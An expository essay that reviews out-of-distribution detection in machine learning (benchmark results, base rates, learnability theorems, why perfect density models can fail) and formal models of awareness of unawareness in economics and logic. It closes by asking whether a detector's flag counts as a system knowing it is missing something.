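Results on clean tests depend heavily on how close the novel classes are to the familiar ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a hard test from 655 photographs that ImageNet had filed under one of its 1,000 classes but that show something else, such as a small striped fish labelled "electric ray". They ran 21 detectors on eight networks, with thresholds that raised false alarms on 5% of familiar images. The table gives the best detector's result on each set for EVA02-L,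 the most accurate of the eight networks at ordinary classification.

| Novel images | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Plants | 98.8% |
| NINCO | 83.1% |
| Textures | 78.8% |
| Mislabelled ImageNet photographs | 35.0% |

No other network did much better on the last set, where the best result was 35.6%. The table supports a narrower conclusion than Li and colleagues draw. A detector trained on familiar classes is not guaranteed to find new ones, but in practice it finds most of those that look very different from the familiar ones.

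Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried vision-language models with negative labels, which are names of things outside the familiar classes. When a language model proposed close relatives of each familiar class as the negative labels, the best detectors flagged about 49% of the mislabelled photographs. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the novel objects, the best one flagged 94%. The image features were therefore good enough, but the detector did best when someone had already named the kinds of objects it was supposed to catch.

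Engineers who tune a detector on sample novelties can overestimate how much they have gained. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted detectors to several sets of novel images. They tested the detectors in the usual way, on fresh images from a set used in the fitting, and more strictly, on images from a set not used in the fitting, as in deployment.

| Familiar data | No fitting | Fitted, usual test | Fitted, stricter test |
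|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

These AUROC figures are for a linear detector that used all the features. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the fitted detector was worse at finding kinds of novelty it had not seen than a score with no fitting. It had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation set did not cause this problem, so modest tuning seems safe.

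Results outside photography can be much worse. *MOOD* (2026) tests detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. Every detector given no novel examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance across 264 settings. The scores still gave some indication of which predictions to distrust, but using them to withhold predictions closed at most 37% of the gap between withholding at random and withholding with perfect knowledge.

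### When familiar data are enough

Learning theorists have asked whether a better algorithm could remove these failures. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider pairs of sources, one of familiar inputs and one of novel inputs, where an algorithm receives data only from the familiar source. They call detection learnable for a collection of such pairs if a single algorithm, as its data grow, approaches the lowest error its kind of rule can reach on each pair.

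"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that detection is not learnable if an algorithm must handle every possible pair of familiar and novel data distributions. The main obstacle is overlap, where familiar and novel things produce the same input. Suppose cats are familiar and foxes are novel, but at a distance both appear in photographs as the same furry shape. The best rule passes these photographs if foxes are rare and flags them if foxes are common. The training photographs are the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot learn which rule to use from them, however many it has.

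Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs never coincide. This can happen even with rules of limited complexity, including those that ordinary neural networks of a fixed size can represent. Limited complexity makes learning possible in standard supervised learning, but it can be insufficient for detection because any finite set of familiar photographs leaves gaps, and novel inputs might lie in any of them.

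They also found that if the familiar data can come from only finitely many sources, detection is learnable exactly when, for each source, a single rule can come close to the lowest error on both the familiar inputs and every possible kind of novel input. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. Fang and colleagues required a single limit on the amount of data needed, whatever the sources turn out to be. Garov and Chaudhuri also allow the amount to depend on the sources. Even then, they prove, the absence of overlap does not suffice. Detection does become learnable if every novel input lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. Their algorithm looks for inputs that could not be novel in any situation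 consistent with the data. With a known gap, this comes down to a simple rule:

1. Pass any input within distance τ of a training example.
2. Flag everything else.

The rule never misses a novel input, because none can lie that close to a familiar one. Its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. The rule closely resembles the nearest-neighbour detector, and it may explain why a detector trained on ImageNet finds plants easy to flag and mislabelled photographs hard. The guarantee depends on knowing in advance that novel inputs lie far enough from familiar ones, which is not true of the wolf pup.

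### Why a perfect density model can fail

Another hope is to model the familiar data so well that improbable inputs stand out. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this can fail even when the model is exactly right. A probability density is an amount of probability per unit of space, so it depends on how someone chose to represent the input. If an invertible function f gives each input x a new representation z = f(x), then in one dimension

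density of z = density of x / |f′(x)|.

Suppose two images have densities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a new encoding stretches the space around the first image eightfold but leaves the space around the second unchanged. The densities become 0.1 and 0.2, so the first image now looks less normal than the second, even though the encoding has neither added nor removed information. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable encoding can give the images almost any ranking. An encoding can also make every density equal, in which case no density threshold can separate the images.

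They also give an example with pixel colours. About one pixel in a thousand is white, one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, and the rest are shades of black. The black pixels are spread over a range of colours about 1,000 times as large as the white range, so black and white have roughly the same density, 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001. A density detector will flag the dark grey pixels and pass the white ones, although a person would pick out the white ones as odd.

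Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with one-dimensional data. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, novel inputs follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model of the familiar data peaks at 0 and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that peaks far to the left fits the familiar data badly, but its AUROC is about 0.92 because it scores inputs as more novel the further right they are, which is the best possible ranking here. In another example, the familiar data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that matches the frequency of each breed will typically rate any dog as about 100 times less likely than any cat, and this difference doesn't help detect novel inputs such as airplanes.

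Le Lan and Dinh recommend comparing the density of familiar inputs with a background density, because stretching the space changes both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The background density is a guess about what novel inputs look like, so the engineer has to state an assumption that a plain density threshold leaves implicit.

### How often a flag is right

Even a detector far better than those in the hard tests would raise mostly false flags if novelty were rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are novel, and the detector flags 95% of these and 5% of familiar inputs. Among 10,000 photographs, 100 are novel and 95 of them get a flag. The other 9,900 are familiar and 495 of them get a flag. The probability that a flagged photograph is novel is

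95 / (95 + 495) = 0.16.

A flag therefore raises the probability of novelty from 1% to about 16%. This multiplies the odds by 19, but about five flags in six are still false. If the engineers could cut the false-alarm rate to 1% without missing more novel inputs, about half the flags would be right.

Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain so many novel examples. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) notes that anomalies make up more than half of some test data, whereas in most real settings their probability should be only slightly above zero. AUROC does not depend on how common novel inputs are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false flags when novel inputs are rare.

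With the 35% detection rate that EVA02-L achieved on mislabelled photographs, the probability that a flagged image is novel drops to 7%. The absence of a flag is little reassurance either, since 0.7% of unflagged images would still be novel, compared with 1% of all images before the detector ran.

In all of these figures, a flag on any novel input counts as correct. Suppose instead that the 100 novel photographs show animals or objects missing from the classifier's list, and that another 200 show cats and dogs in strange lighting. If the detector flags 95% of each group, it flags 95 of the first and 190 of the second, along with 485 of the 9,700 ordinary photographs. Only 95 of the 770 flags, or about 12%, are then for something outside the hypothesis space.

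## Can an agent know that it is unaware of something without knowing what?

Even a correct flag doesn't identify the new possibility, so a system could learn from it at most that something is missing. The physician who refers a patient to a specialist seems to know that her own list of diseases is incomplete in this way. Her state of mind is hard to describe formally, because the usual economic model of knowledge rules out unawareness when combined with four assumptions that look harmless.

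### The impossibility result

In the usual model, an analyst lists every state the world might be in, and Ω is the set of all these states. An event is a set of states, so "it is raining" is the set of states in which it rains. For any event E, K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E holds, and U(E) is the set of states in which she is unaware of E. The event ¬E contains every state outside E, and E ⊆ F means that every state in E is also in F. The empty set, ∅, is the event that never happens.

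Economists often assume negative introspection, the rule that an agent who does not know something knows that she does not know it. Unawareness breaks this rule. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who plans a house and never thinks that city regulations might forbid his driveway. He does not know that they will, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he does not know. Several economists had tried to model unawareness by dropping negative introspection and keeping the rest of the model. Dekel and colleagues proved that this fails if the model meets four conditions.

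| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) and U(E) ⊆ ¬K¬K(E) | An agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it. |
| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | An agent never knows that she is unaware of the particular event E. |
| AU reflection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | An agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E. |
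| Necessitation | K(Ω) = Ω | An agent always knows whatever is true in every state, such as "it is raining or it is not". |

(Dekel and colleagues call the third condition AU introspection. The name in the table is Schipper's.) From these conditions it follows that U(E) = ∅ for every event E, so nobody is ever unaware of anything. The proof takes four steps:

1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU reflection.
2. U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)), by plausibility, applied to the event U(E) in place of E.
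3. ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω), because KU introspection says that K(U(E)) is empty, and the negation of the empty set is Ω.
4. ¬K(Ω) = ∅, because necessitation says that K(Ω) contains every state.

Suppose the physician is unaware of some disease. By the first two steps, she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of it. But she can never know that she is unaware of it, so "she does not know that she is unaware of it" is true in every state. By necessitation, she knows whatever is true in every state, so she knows this too, which contradicts the result of the first two steps.

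Dropping necessitation does not help if the model keeps monotonicity, the rule that E ⊆ F implies K(E) ⊆ K(F). The first three steps still show that an agent who is unaware of some event does not know Ω. Every event implies Ω, so by monotonicity she knows nothing. A weaker form of necessitation requires only that an agent who is aware of some event knows Ω, since she can see that the event implies itself. An agent who is unaware of one event is then unaware of every event and knows nothing.

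Dekel and colleagues illustrate the problem with Sherlock Holmes's companion, Watson. If a man breaks in, the dog barks and Watson realises that there is a man. If a strange dog gets in, the cat howls and Watson realises that there is a strange dog. On a quiet night Watson draws no conclusion and considers all three states possible. He does not know that a man has broken in, and he does not know that he does not know it, because he considers possible a state in which he would know. He therefore seems to be unaware of the break-in on quiet nights and only then, so "Watson is unaware of the break-in" is the same event as "the night is quiet". But Watson does not know in any state that the night is quiet, so he always knows that he does not know it. By the same test, he is aware of the quiet night, and so of his own unawareness of the break-in, which violates AU reflection.

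Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same states for both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of the world. If an agent has never thought of a possibility, the states she has in mind should leave it out, so that it is neither true nor false in them. But in a standard model, every event is either true or false in every state.

### Must the conditions hold in every state?

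Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but deny that it rules out standard models. Analysts include some states in a model because they describe situations that could arise, and others only because an agent considers them possible. For example, to model rational people who doubt each other's rationality, an analyst needs states in which people are irrational, even if the analyst doesn't predict that anyone will be. Fritz and Lederman call the first kind of state real. They argue that the reasons for accepting plausibility, KU introspection and AU reflection support these conditions only in real states, whereas the proof requires them to hold in every state.

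They back this up with a standard model that has four states:

| State | States the agent considers possible | Groups of states she does not distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | 2 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} |
| 3 | 3 | {1}, {3}, {2, 4} |
| 4 | 4 | {1}, {4}, {2, 3} |

In each state, the agent is aware of exactly those events that do not split a group. In state 1 she is unaware of the event {2}, because it splits the group {2, 3, 4}. The same is true in states 3 and 4, so U({2}) = {1, 3, 4}. If only state 1 is real, all three conditions hold where required, and necessitation holds everywhere. The proof fails at its third step because in states 3 and 4 the agent knows that she is unaware of {2}, so K(U({2})) is not empty.

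Fritz and Lederman argue that the other two conditions, AU reflection and plausibility, call for including states that break KU introspection. Together, the two conditions imply that an agent who is unaware of an event does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of it. The usual way to represent this is to let her consider possible a state in which she does know that she is unaware of it.

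The model also describes someone like the physician. In every state the agent is unaware of some event, so in state 1 she knows that she is unaware of something. But for each event there is at least one state in which she is aware of it, and in state 1 she cannot rule that state out. So there is no particular event that she knows she is unaware of.

Fritz and Lederman do have to give up another common assumption, that an agent who is aware of "E and F" is aware of E and of F. Anyone aware of E would then be aware of every event:

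1. E is the same set of states as "E and Ω", so she is aware of Ω.
2. Awareness of an event includes awareness of its negation, so she is aware of ∅.
3. ∅ is the same set as "∅ and F" for any F, so she is aware of F.

They reject the assumption with an example. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" and "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" are both true in no state, so they express the same event, ∅. A person with no concept of a black hole can still entertain ∅ by thinking about sheep. The assumption is reasonable for sentences but not for sets of states, because a set is the same whichever concepts are used to describe it.

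### Models with incomplete states

Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Schipper changed the states themselves, replacing the single set Ω with several sets, called spaces, whose states differ in what they can describe. Schipper illustrates their model with the sale of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would cut the value by $20, and the buyer has thought of an innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of what the other has in mind. The richest space has four states, which describe both the lawsuit and the innovation. Two smaller spaces have two states each, with one space describing only the lawsuit and the other only the innovation. The poorest space has a single state that describes neither. Whichever of the four states in the richest space is true, the owner considers possible only the two states that describe the lawsuit and omit the innovation.

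In this model, an event and its negation contain only states from spaces that can express the event. The owner's states therefore belong neither to "the innovation succeeds" nor to its negation. This changes the third step of the impossibility proof. K(U(E)) is still empty, but its negation is now the set of all states that can express E, which may be smaller than the set of all states. An agent who is unaware of E does not know this smaller event, so the proof ends with the harmless conclusion that U(E) is contained in U(E).

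If the lawsuit and the innovation each have a probability of one half, the owner values a share at $90 and the buyer values it at $110, so both are glad to trade at $100. Neither considers that the other may have thought of something relevant. Schipper reports that Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung proved that such trades do not occur between agents who always consider it possible that they are unaware of something. Awareness of unawareness can therefore change what people do even when they do not know what they are unaware of.

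*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) uses a single set of states, some less complete than others. For example, one state might leave open whether the dog barked, while two more specific states settle it, one each way. The less specific state belongs neither to "the dog barked" nor to its negation, although negation still obeys the ordinary laws of logic. An agent can be aware of the less specific state without being aware of the more specific ones.

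Holliday avoids the impossibility result by weakening plausibility. Suppose Watson is unaware of the possibility that the dog barks. By KU introspection, he can never know that he is unaware of it, so the event "Watson does not know that he is unaware of barking" is Ω. Watson knows Ω, perhaps because he has thought "it is raining or it is not". Plausibility implies that he must also have thought about barking to know Ω, but he need not have. Holliday compares this implication to supposing that a student who is aware of a number must be aware of every other number from which one could calculate it. The weaker condition excludes the cases in which ¬K(E) equals Ω.

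Holliday also objects to a popular definition, which Heifetz, Meier and Schipper use, that an agent is unaware of E exactly when she does not know E and does not know that she does not know it. Suppose an investor believes he knows that a firm is profitable. He does not know this, because the firm is unprofitable, and he does not know that he does not know it, because he thinks he does. The definition therefore classes him as unaware of the possibility that the firm is profitable, even though he is thinking about it.

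### "This p" and "some x"

KU introspection rules out an agent knowing that she is unaware of a particular event, but it does not rule out her knowing that there is some event of which she is unaware. The difference is easier to see if we work with sentences, because a sentence shows which concepts it uses.

In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced awareness structures, which attach to each state a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. An agent implicitly knows a sentence if it is true in every state she considers possible, and explicitly knows it if she is also aware of it. Many later models add that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every basic proposition in it.

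Write Ap for "the agent is aware of p" and Xp for "the agent explicitly knows p". Suppose that she explicitly knows she is unaware of p, or X¬Ap. This is impossible:

1. Explicit knowledge requires awareness, so she is aware of the sentence ¬Ap.
2. The proposition p appears in that sentence, so she is aware of p.
3. Whatever she knows is true, so she is unaware of p, which contradicts the second step.

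Halpern and Rêgo added variables and quantifiers to the language, so that it can express "there is some x of which I am unaware", or ∃x¬Ax. No basic proposition appears in this sentence, so the contradiction does not arise. The agent can explicitly know that the sentence is true, which they write as X∃x¬Ax, without explicitly knowing ¬Ap for any p. Moving the quantifier to the front gives ∃xX¬Ax, which says instead that there is a particular x of which she knows she is unaware.

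In one of their examples, an investor and a broker both know that the NASDAQ, a stock index, is more likely to rise than to fall tomorrow. The broker also knows that Amazon will announce a large increase in earnings, a possibility the investor has never considered. The investor explicitly knows that the broker is aware of something that he himself is not. He can know this without having Amazon's earnings in mind, because the statement he knows does not mention Amazon.

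In this logic, the variable x ranges only over sentences that contain no quantifiers. Without this limit, a sentence such as "every sentence is true" would have to be checked against itself. If awareness of a sentence depends only on the basic propositions in it, every agent is automatically aware of "there is something of which I am unaware", which contains none. Halpern and Rêgo think this is unreasonable for many applications and offer a weaker rule, under which an agent may never have considered whether it is unaware of something.

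### Being unsure whether anything is missing

In the first version of the logic, under the usual assumption that agents know what they are aware of, an agent can never be unsure whether she is aware of everything. Every world (the logic's term for a state) has the same language, and the agent is aware of the same sentences in every world she considers possible. Her awareness therefore covers the whole language either in all of these worlds or in none of them, and she knows which. An agent with any gap in her awareness would automatically know that she had one, which is hardly true of people.

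Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, correct this by letting the language vary from world to world. They use a model with two worlds, which could describe a physician who has heard of only one disease. Let p mean that the patient has this disease, and q that the patient has another disease that the physician has never heard of.

| | World s | World t |
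|---|---|---|
| Basic propositions in the language | p | p and q |
| Basic propositions she is aware of | p | p |
| Worlds she considers possible | s and t | s and t |
| "I am aware of everything" | True | False |
| "There is something of which I am unaware" | False | True |

She is aware of the same proposition in both worlds, so the model satisfies the rule that agents know what they are aware of. But the language of world t contains more than that proposition. Each of the last two sentences is false in a world she considers possible, so she knows neither, and she is unsure whether her list is complete.

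World s also shows why a rule of logic called the Barcan formula has to change. Under this rule, if the physician knows that something is true of each sentence, she also knows that it is true of all sentences. In world s, the only sentences are those built from p, and she knows of each one that she is aware of it. But she does not know that she is aware of every sentence, because there would be more sentences in world t.

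A small change to the model represents the physician who is sure that something is missing. World s is replaced with a world u whose language contains p and r, where r stands for a different unknown disease, and she considers t and u possible. In each world, something is missing, so she knows that she is unaware of something. But q is missing only in t and r only in u, so there is no single proposition that she is unaware of in both.

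The letters q and r are only labels, and Halpern and Rêgo show that swapping one label for another makes no difference to what the agent knows. The number of labels does matter, since a world with two unknown diseases differs from a world with one. They also discuss an optional condition that no label for an unknown proposition appears in every world the agent considers possible. An agent can also know something about what she is missing. For example, the physician might know that there is a fact she is unaware of but the specialist knows. Halpern and Rêgo add that someone may eventually have enough partial information about an unknown thing that people coin a name for it. Their logic describes the agent before and after such a change but not the change itself.

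Simpler languages can express some of the same ideas. Schipper describes work by Thomas Ågotnes and Natasha Alechina, who replaced the quantifiers with fixed sentences such as "agent a is aware of everything". Their agents also could not be unsure whether they were aware of everything, a limit that Oliver Walker later removed. Such a language still cannot express how many things an agent is unaware of.

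Halpern and Rêgo remarked that it was unclear how to describe knowledge of unawareness in the model with several spaces. Schipper addressed this in 2022 by giving each state a domain of discourse, a set of events that people might talk about there. The set can include events that the state itself is not rich enough to describe. Schipper remembers economics seminars at the University of Bonn where, as an undergraduate, he heard statements that made no sense to him but that others in the room evidently understood. He could tell that he was missing something but could not say what. In the model, quantifiers range over the domain of discourse, so an agent can know that there might be an event of which she is unaware. KU introspection and AU reflection both still hold, and the model needs no sentences, which makes it closer to the models economists normally use.

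### What Rathke's theorem rules out

Rathke's theorem about knowing everything needs only two assumptions. Truth says that K(E) ⊆ E, so an agent knows only what is true. Monotonicity is the rule that weaker events are known whenever stronger ones are. Rathke does not assume necessitation, so K(Ω) can be smaller than Ω, and ¬K(Ω) stands for what the agent lacks. The theorem is that

K(¬K(Ω)) = ∅,

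which means that there is no state in which she knows ¬K(Ω). The proof is short:

1. By truth, K(¬K(Ω)) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).
2. ¬K(Ω) is a subset of Ω, so by monotonicity K(¬K(Ω)) ⊆ K(Ω).
3. No state is in both K(Ω) and ¬K(Ω), so K(¬K(Ω)) is empty.

Suppose there are four states, in which the patient has influenza, measles, Lyme disease or a disease that nobody has described. The physician has heard of only the first two, and K(E) contains whichever of these two states are in E. Then K(Ω) is {influenza, measles}, and ¬K(Ω) is {Lyme disease, undescribed disease}. Since ¬K(Ω) contains neither influenza nor measles, K(¬K(Ω)) is empty, so she cannot know that the true state is one of the last two.

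Rathke concludes that the agent cannot know whether she knows everything, because reflecting on ¬K(Ω) gives her the empty set whether or not ¬K(Ω) is itself empty. This does not rule out the state of mind of the real physician, who knows a great deal when she makes her referral, because the theorem is about a much more extreme case. By monotonicity, K(E) ⊆ K(Ω) for every event E, so in any state outside K(Ω) the agent knows nothing. If the patient has Lyme disease, the physician in this example does not even know that the patient is ill. The theorem proves that nobody can know that she is in a state where she knows nothing.

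Rathke also considers an agent who learns. Let K₀ describe her knowledge at first and K₁ her knowledge later. Suppose she learns that an event E is the case, where E lies entirely outside K₀(Ω). Then E ⊆ ¬K₀(Ω), and monotonicity gives

K₁(E) ⊆ K₁(¬K₀(Ω)).

She now knows E in some states, so the left side is not empty, and therefore neither is the right side. She can know that she did not know everything before. In the example, suppose the specialist tells the physician about Lyme disease, so that K₁(E) contains whichever of the first three states are in E. Then K₁(¬K₀(Ω)) is {Lyme disease}, and in that state she knows that her old list was incomplete. But K₁(¬K₁(Ω)) is still empty, so she cannot know that her new list is incomplete.

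It matters that E lies entirely outside K₀(Ω). Someone who sees a coin land heads also learns something new, but she already knew it would be heads or tails. K₀(Ω) was already equal to Ω, so the toss reveals no earlier gap of this kind.

### Do the two results conflict?

Halpern and Rêgo allow an agent to know that she is unaware of something, while Rathke seems to deny it, because their assumptions differ. Rathke's model has no quantifier, so it cannot express the event "there is some event of which I am unaware" and must use ¬K(Ω) instead. Halpern and Rêgo's agents know every tautology of which they are aware, so they always know something. Their explicit knowledge is also not fully monotonic. An agent who knows p but is unaware of q does not explicitly know "p or q", although it follows from p.

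The results are nevertheless compatible, as Fritz and Lederman's four-state model proves. Its agent satisfies truth and monotonicity, so Rathke's theorem applies to her, but only trivially, because she also satisfies necessitation, which makes ¬K(Ω) empty. In state 1 she still knows that there is some event she is unaware of. The theorem therefore cannot rule out such knowledge, even for agents who meet Rathke's assumptions.

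Given Rathke's result about learning, the physician has no proof that her new list is also incomplete. Simon Grant and John Quiggin, whose argument Schipper cites, think people should infer by induction that they are still missing something, based on past surprises and on what others have failed to consider. This inference can be wrong, since a list that has been incomplete ten times might now be complete. But it gives the physician good reason to believe that she is still missing something, which is all that awareness of unawareness requires, even if she does not know it in the strict sense these logics use.

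## Is a detector's flag a case of awareness of unawareness?

A flag, like the physician's referral, can result in a puzzling case going to someone who may know more. But the physician refers her patient because she believes her list of diseases is incomplete. Whether a system with a detector believes anything similar depends on what the rest of the system does with the flag. There are at least four ways to interpret the flag.

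| Reading | What the flag does |
|---|---|
| Signal | It alerts the people who run the system, which itself believes nothing about missing possibilities. |
| Evidence | It raises the probability of a catch-all that the system already had. |
| First thought | It leads the system to consider, for the first time, that something is missing. |
| Pointer | It leads the system to believe that this particular input is of a kind it has not conceived of. |

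The same detector could fit different readings in different systems.

### A signal for the designer

Engineers install a detector because they already believe that unlisted inputs will arrive. The detector only compares two numbers, neither of which represents a missing class. On the signal reading, the system has no beliefs, just as a smoke alarm has none, and only the engineers and the staff who look at flagged photographs have awareness of unawareness.

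This argument from the detector's simplicity does not settle what the whole system believes, because the detector is only one component. The physician's suspicion presumably starts with some process in her brain that compares symptoms with remembered cases. No single step of that process is a belief about missing diseases, but she has the belief because the result enters her reasoning. The signal reading is right about a system that makes no further use of the flag, but it may be wrong about a system that reasons with its flags.

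### Evidence for a catch-all

If a system's prior includes a catch-all hypothesis, a flag is ordinary evidence for it. In the earlier example that included cats and dogs in strange lighting, a flag raised the probability that the input was outside the classifier's list from 1% to about 12%. On this reading, the system was aware of its unawareness before the flag, as the physician was before the patient walked in, and the flag only made it more likely that the current input was something the list didn't cover.

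A system without a catch-all can also update on a flag, but only by shifting probability among the classes it already has. Suppose it gives a photograph of an airplane a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and its detector flags dogs twice as often as cats. After a flag, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57. The two probabilities still add up to one, so the system leaves no probability for the photograph showing neither animal.

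Not every entry called "other" expresses unawareness. The shelter's intake form might have an "other" box that the staff tick for rabbits and parrots, which they already know about. A catch-all expresses awareness of unawareness only if it also covers things that the agent could not list if asked.

### A first thought that something is missing

A medical student who has memorised a textbook might never have wondered whether it is complete. When she meets a patient whose illness fits nothing in it, her surprise could prompt the thought that some diseases are not in the book. Halpern and Rêgo's weaker rule for awareness allows for agents who, like the student before she met this patient, have never considered whether they are unaware of something. A detector's flag might play the same role for a machine as surprise does for the student.

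The student's surprise has this effect only because she could already form the thought. She has the concepts "disease", "some" and "not in the book", and an on-or-off flag cannot supply them. *Object-Based Unawareness* (Board and Chung, 2007) rules out the first-thought reading altogether, because its logic assumes that an agent is automatically aware of any statement that mentions no specific object. A legislator who has overlooked a particular loophole can therefore still think "this law has some loophole or other". In this logic, a flag could make someone believe that statement but could not be what first enables them to think it.

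An engineer could write a program that adds "something is missing" to its hypotheses when a flag appears, but the thought would then come from the engineer, and the flag would only trigger it. Reading a flag as awareness of unawareness is more plausible for a system that already has a rich language but has not yet applied it to its own gaps, which might be true of some language models.

### This input, some unknown kind

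The pointer reading needs a logic that can distinguish an object from its kind. In Board and Chung's model, agents are unaware of a fact because they are unaware of some object in it. Each possible world has its own set of real objects, so a legislator drafting a bill of rights can be unsure whether he has missed any rights. Similarly, Halpern and Rêgo's agents can be unsure whether they are aware of everything.

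The same logic gives the wrong result for the airplane. One of its axioms is that an agent who is aware of a statement about certain objects is aware of every other statement about those objects. Call the photograph *i*. The classifier is aware of "*i* is a cat", so by this axiom it is also aware of "*i* is an airplane". But the classifier has the photograph and lacks the category "airplane", so it is unaware of a property.

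Schipper describes a logic by Giacomo Sillari that covers properties as well. Each agent has its own domain of objects and record of which objects have which properties. It is aware of "*x* is P" only if *x* is in its domain and its record lists *x* as having P. A classifier can then be aware of the photograph without being aware that it shows an airplane. But the logic's quantifiers range only over objects, so it cannot express "this has some property I am unaware of".

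Halpern and Piermont (2018), in *Partial Awareness*, allow quantifiers over properties. Their example is a buyer who has read about quantum computers but has never heard of the quantum states on which they depend. She knows that a quantum computer is a computer with some further property, although she cannot describe the property. In their notation, with A for "is aware that", a first attempt at the pointer reading is

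∃P (P(i) ∧ ¬A P(i)),

or "input *i* has some property that the system is not aware of". This is too weak. Properties in their logic include negations, so a photograph of a cat has the property of not being an airplane, which the system is equally unaware of. The formula is true of every input as soon as the system is unaware of any property at all. The airplane differs from the cat because nothing on the system's list applies to it, so the belief should be

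B[¬Cat(i) ∧ ¬Dog(i) ∧ ∃P (P(i) ∧ ¬A P(i))],

where B means "the system believes that". To form this belief, the system needs only the photograph, the concepts "cat" and "dog", and the ability to think of "some property".

Philosophers would call this belief *de re* about the photograph and *de dicto* about its kind. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (Naumov and Pavlova, 2025) explains the distinction with an example. Ann leaves a museum and sees a parked car, not knowing that it is an unmarked police car. She is aware of the police car *de re*, because the car itself is in front of her. Her phone then tells her that the self-driving taxi she booked has arrived nearby. She is aware of the taxi *de dicto*, because she knows that there is one but not which car it is. *De re* awareness alone requires very little, since Ann has no idea that the police are there. A classifier that labels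 the airplane "cat" is in a similar position.

The combination is more useful than a general belief that something is missing. The physician was already sure that there were diseases she had never heard of, and she learns from the symptoms that this patient may have one. An agent can also act on a belief about a particular case. Halpern and Piermont's buyer cannot write a contract that excludes the wrong kind of quantum computer, because she cannot describe the difference between the kinds. But if she learns that one company's machines are all of the wrong kind, she can demand the right to return any machine of that company's type. Similarly, a system could store a flagged photograph as "whatever photograph 4,127 shows" and check whether later photographs resemble it, before anyone gives the system the concept of an airplane.

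The main objection is that a flagged input often contains nothing of an unknown kind. Most flags at the shelter were for cats and dogs, so a belief that an unknown kind was present would have been false. A flag also applies to the whole input, so if a photograph shows a cat beside a drone, it does not show which of the two caused it. And some missing possibilities do not appear in any input. For example, a robot's model of a familiar room may not include the possibility that opening a valve will flood the floor below.

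The pointer reading is compatible with the evidence reading. If the catch-all is "this photograph shows none of the things I have listed", a flag raises the probability of a belief about a particular photograph. The evidence reading describes how the flag changes that belief, and the pointer reading describes what the belief is about.

### Tests that separate the readings

An output labelled "unknown" does not prove that a system can represent the thought "there is some x". If it can, it should also be able to draw conclusions from that thought, as Halpern and Piermont's buyer can work out consequences of a property she cannot describe. The physician would stop sending patients to a specialist if she learned that the specialist had studied exactly the same list of diseases, whereas a system that only follows the rule "if flagged, refer" would keep referring them.

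Experimenters can test whether the flag reaches the system's planning by switching it on or off for the same input and checking whether the system acts differently. If it doesn't, only people can be using the flag.

**Does the flag concern missing causes and outcomes, or only odd inputs?** A flag that depends on appearance can go off when nothing is missing from the list, as with the cat under the heat lamp, and it will not go off when a familiar scene has an unlisted outcome. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) argues that current agents that act on their own initiative have the second problem, because they treat every relevant unknown as a variable already in their description of the task. When the description leaves something out, their confidence can be well calibrated within it, and they can keep acting because nothing signals uncertainty.

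A system that fails either of the first two tests fits only the signal reading. A system that passes both fits the evidence reading if it gave some weight to missing possibilities before the flag, and the first-thought reading if it did not. The pointer reading also requires the belief to be about the particular input.

| System | Represents "some x" | Flag reaches planning | Concerns missing causes or outcomes | Best reading |
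|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare classifier with a detector attached | No | No | No | Signal |
| Classifier with a reject option | No | Only through a fixed rule | Only by accident | Signal |
| Planner with a catch-all | In a limited form | Yes, if engineers connect it | Yes | Evidence |
| Language model | It can write the sentence | In some models | Rarely tested | Depends on the model |

The classifier with a reject option would keep forwarding photographs even to a staff member who also knew only cats and dogs. If its rule uses the top probability, it also rejects blurred photographs of cats and dogs. It is still the most tempting of these to credit with awareness, because it behaves much like the physician.

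*Unintended Consequences* (2026) models a planner that comes closer to awareness of unawareness. The planner learns how its actions cause outcomes, but the true causal model may not be among those it considers. It can't assign probabilities to the missing models because it doesn't know which ones they are. Instead, it keeps a separate number ξ(a) for each action *a*, its belief about how likely that action is to produce a surprising outcome. It uses a rule to update these numbers as outcomes come in, and it assigns a value to unknown outcomes so that it can compare actions.

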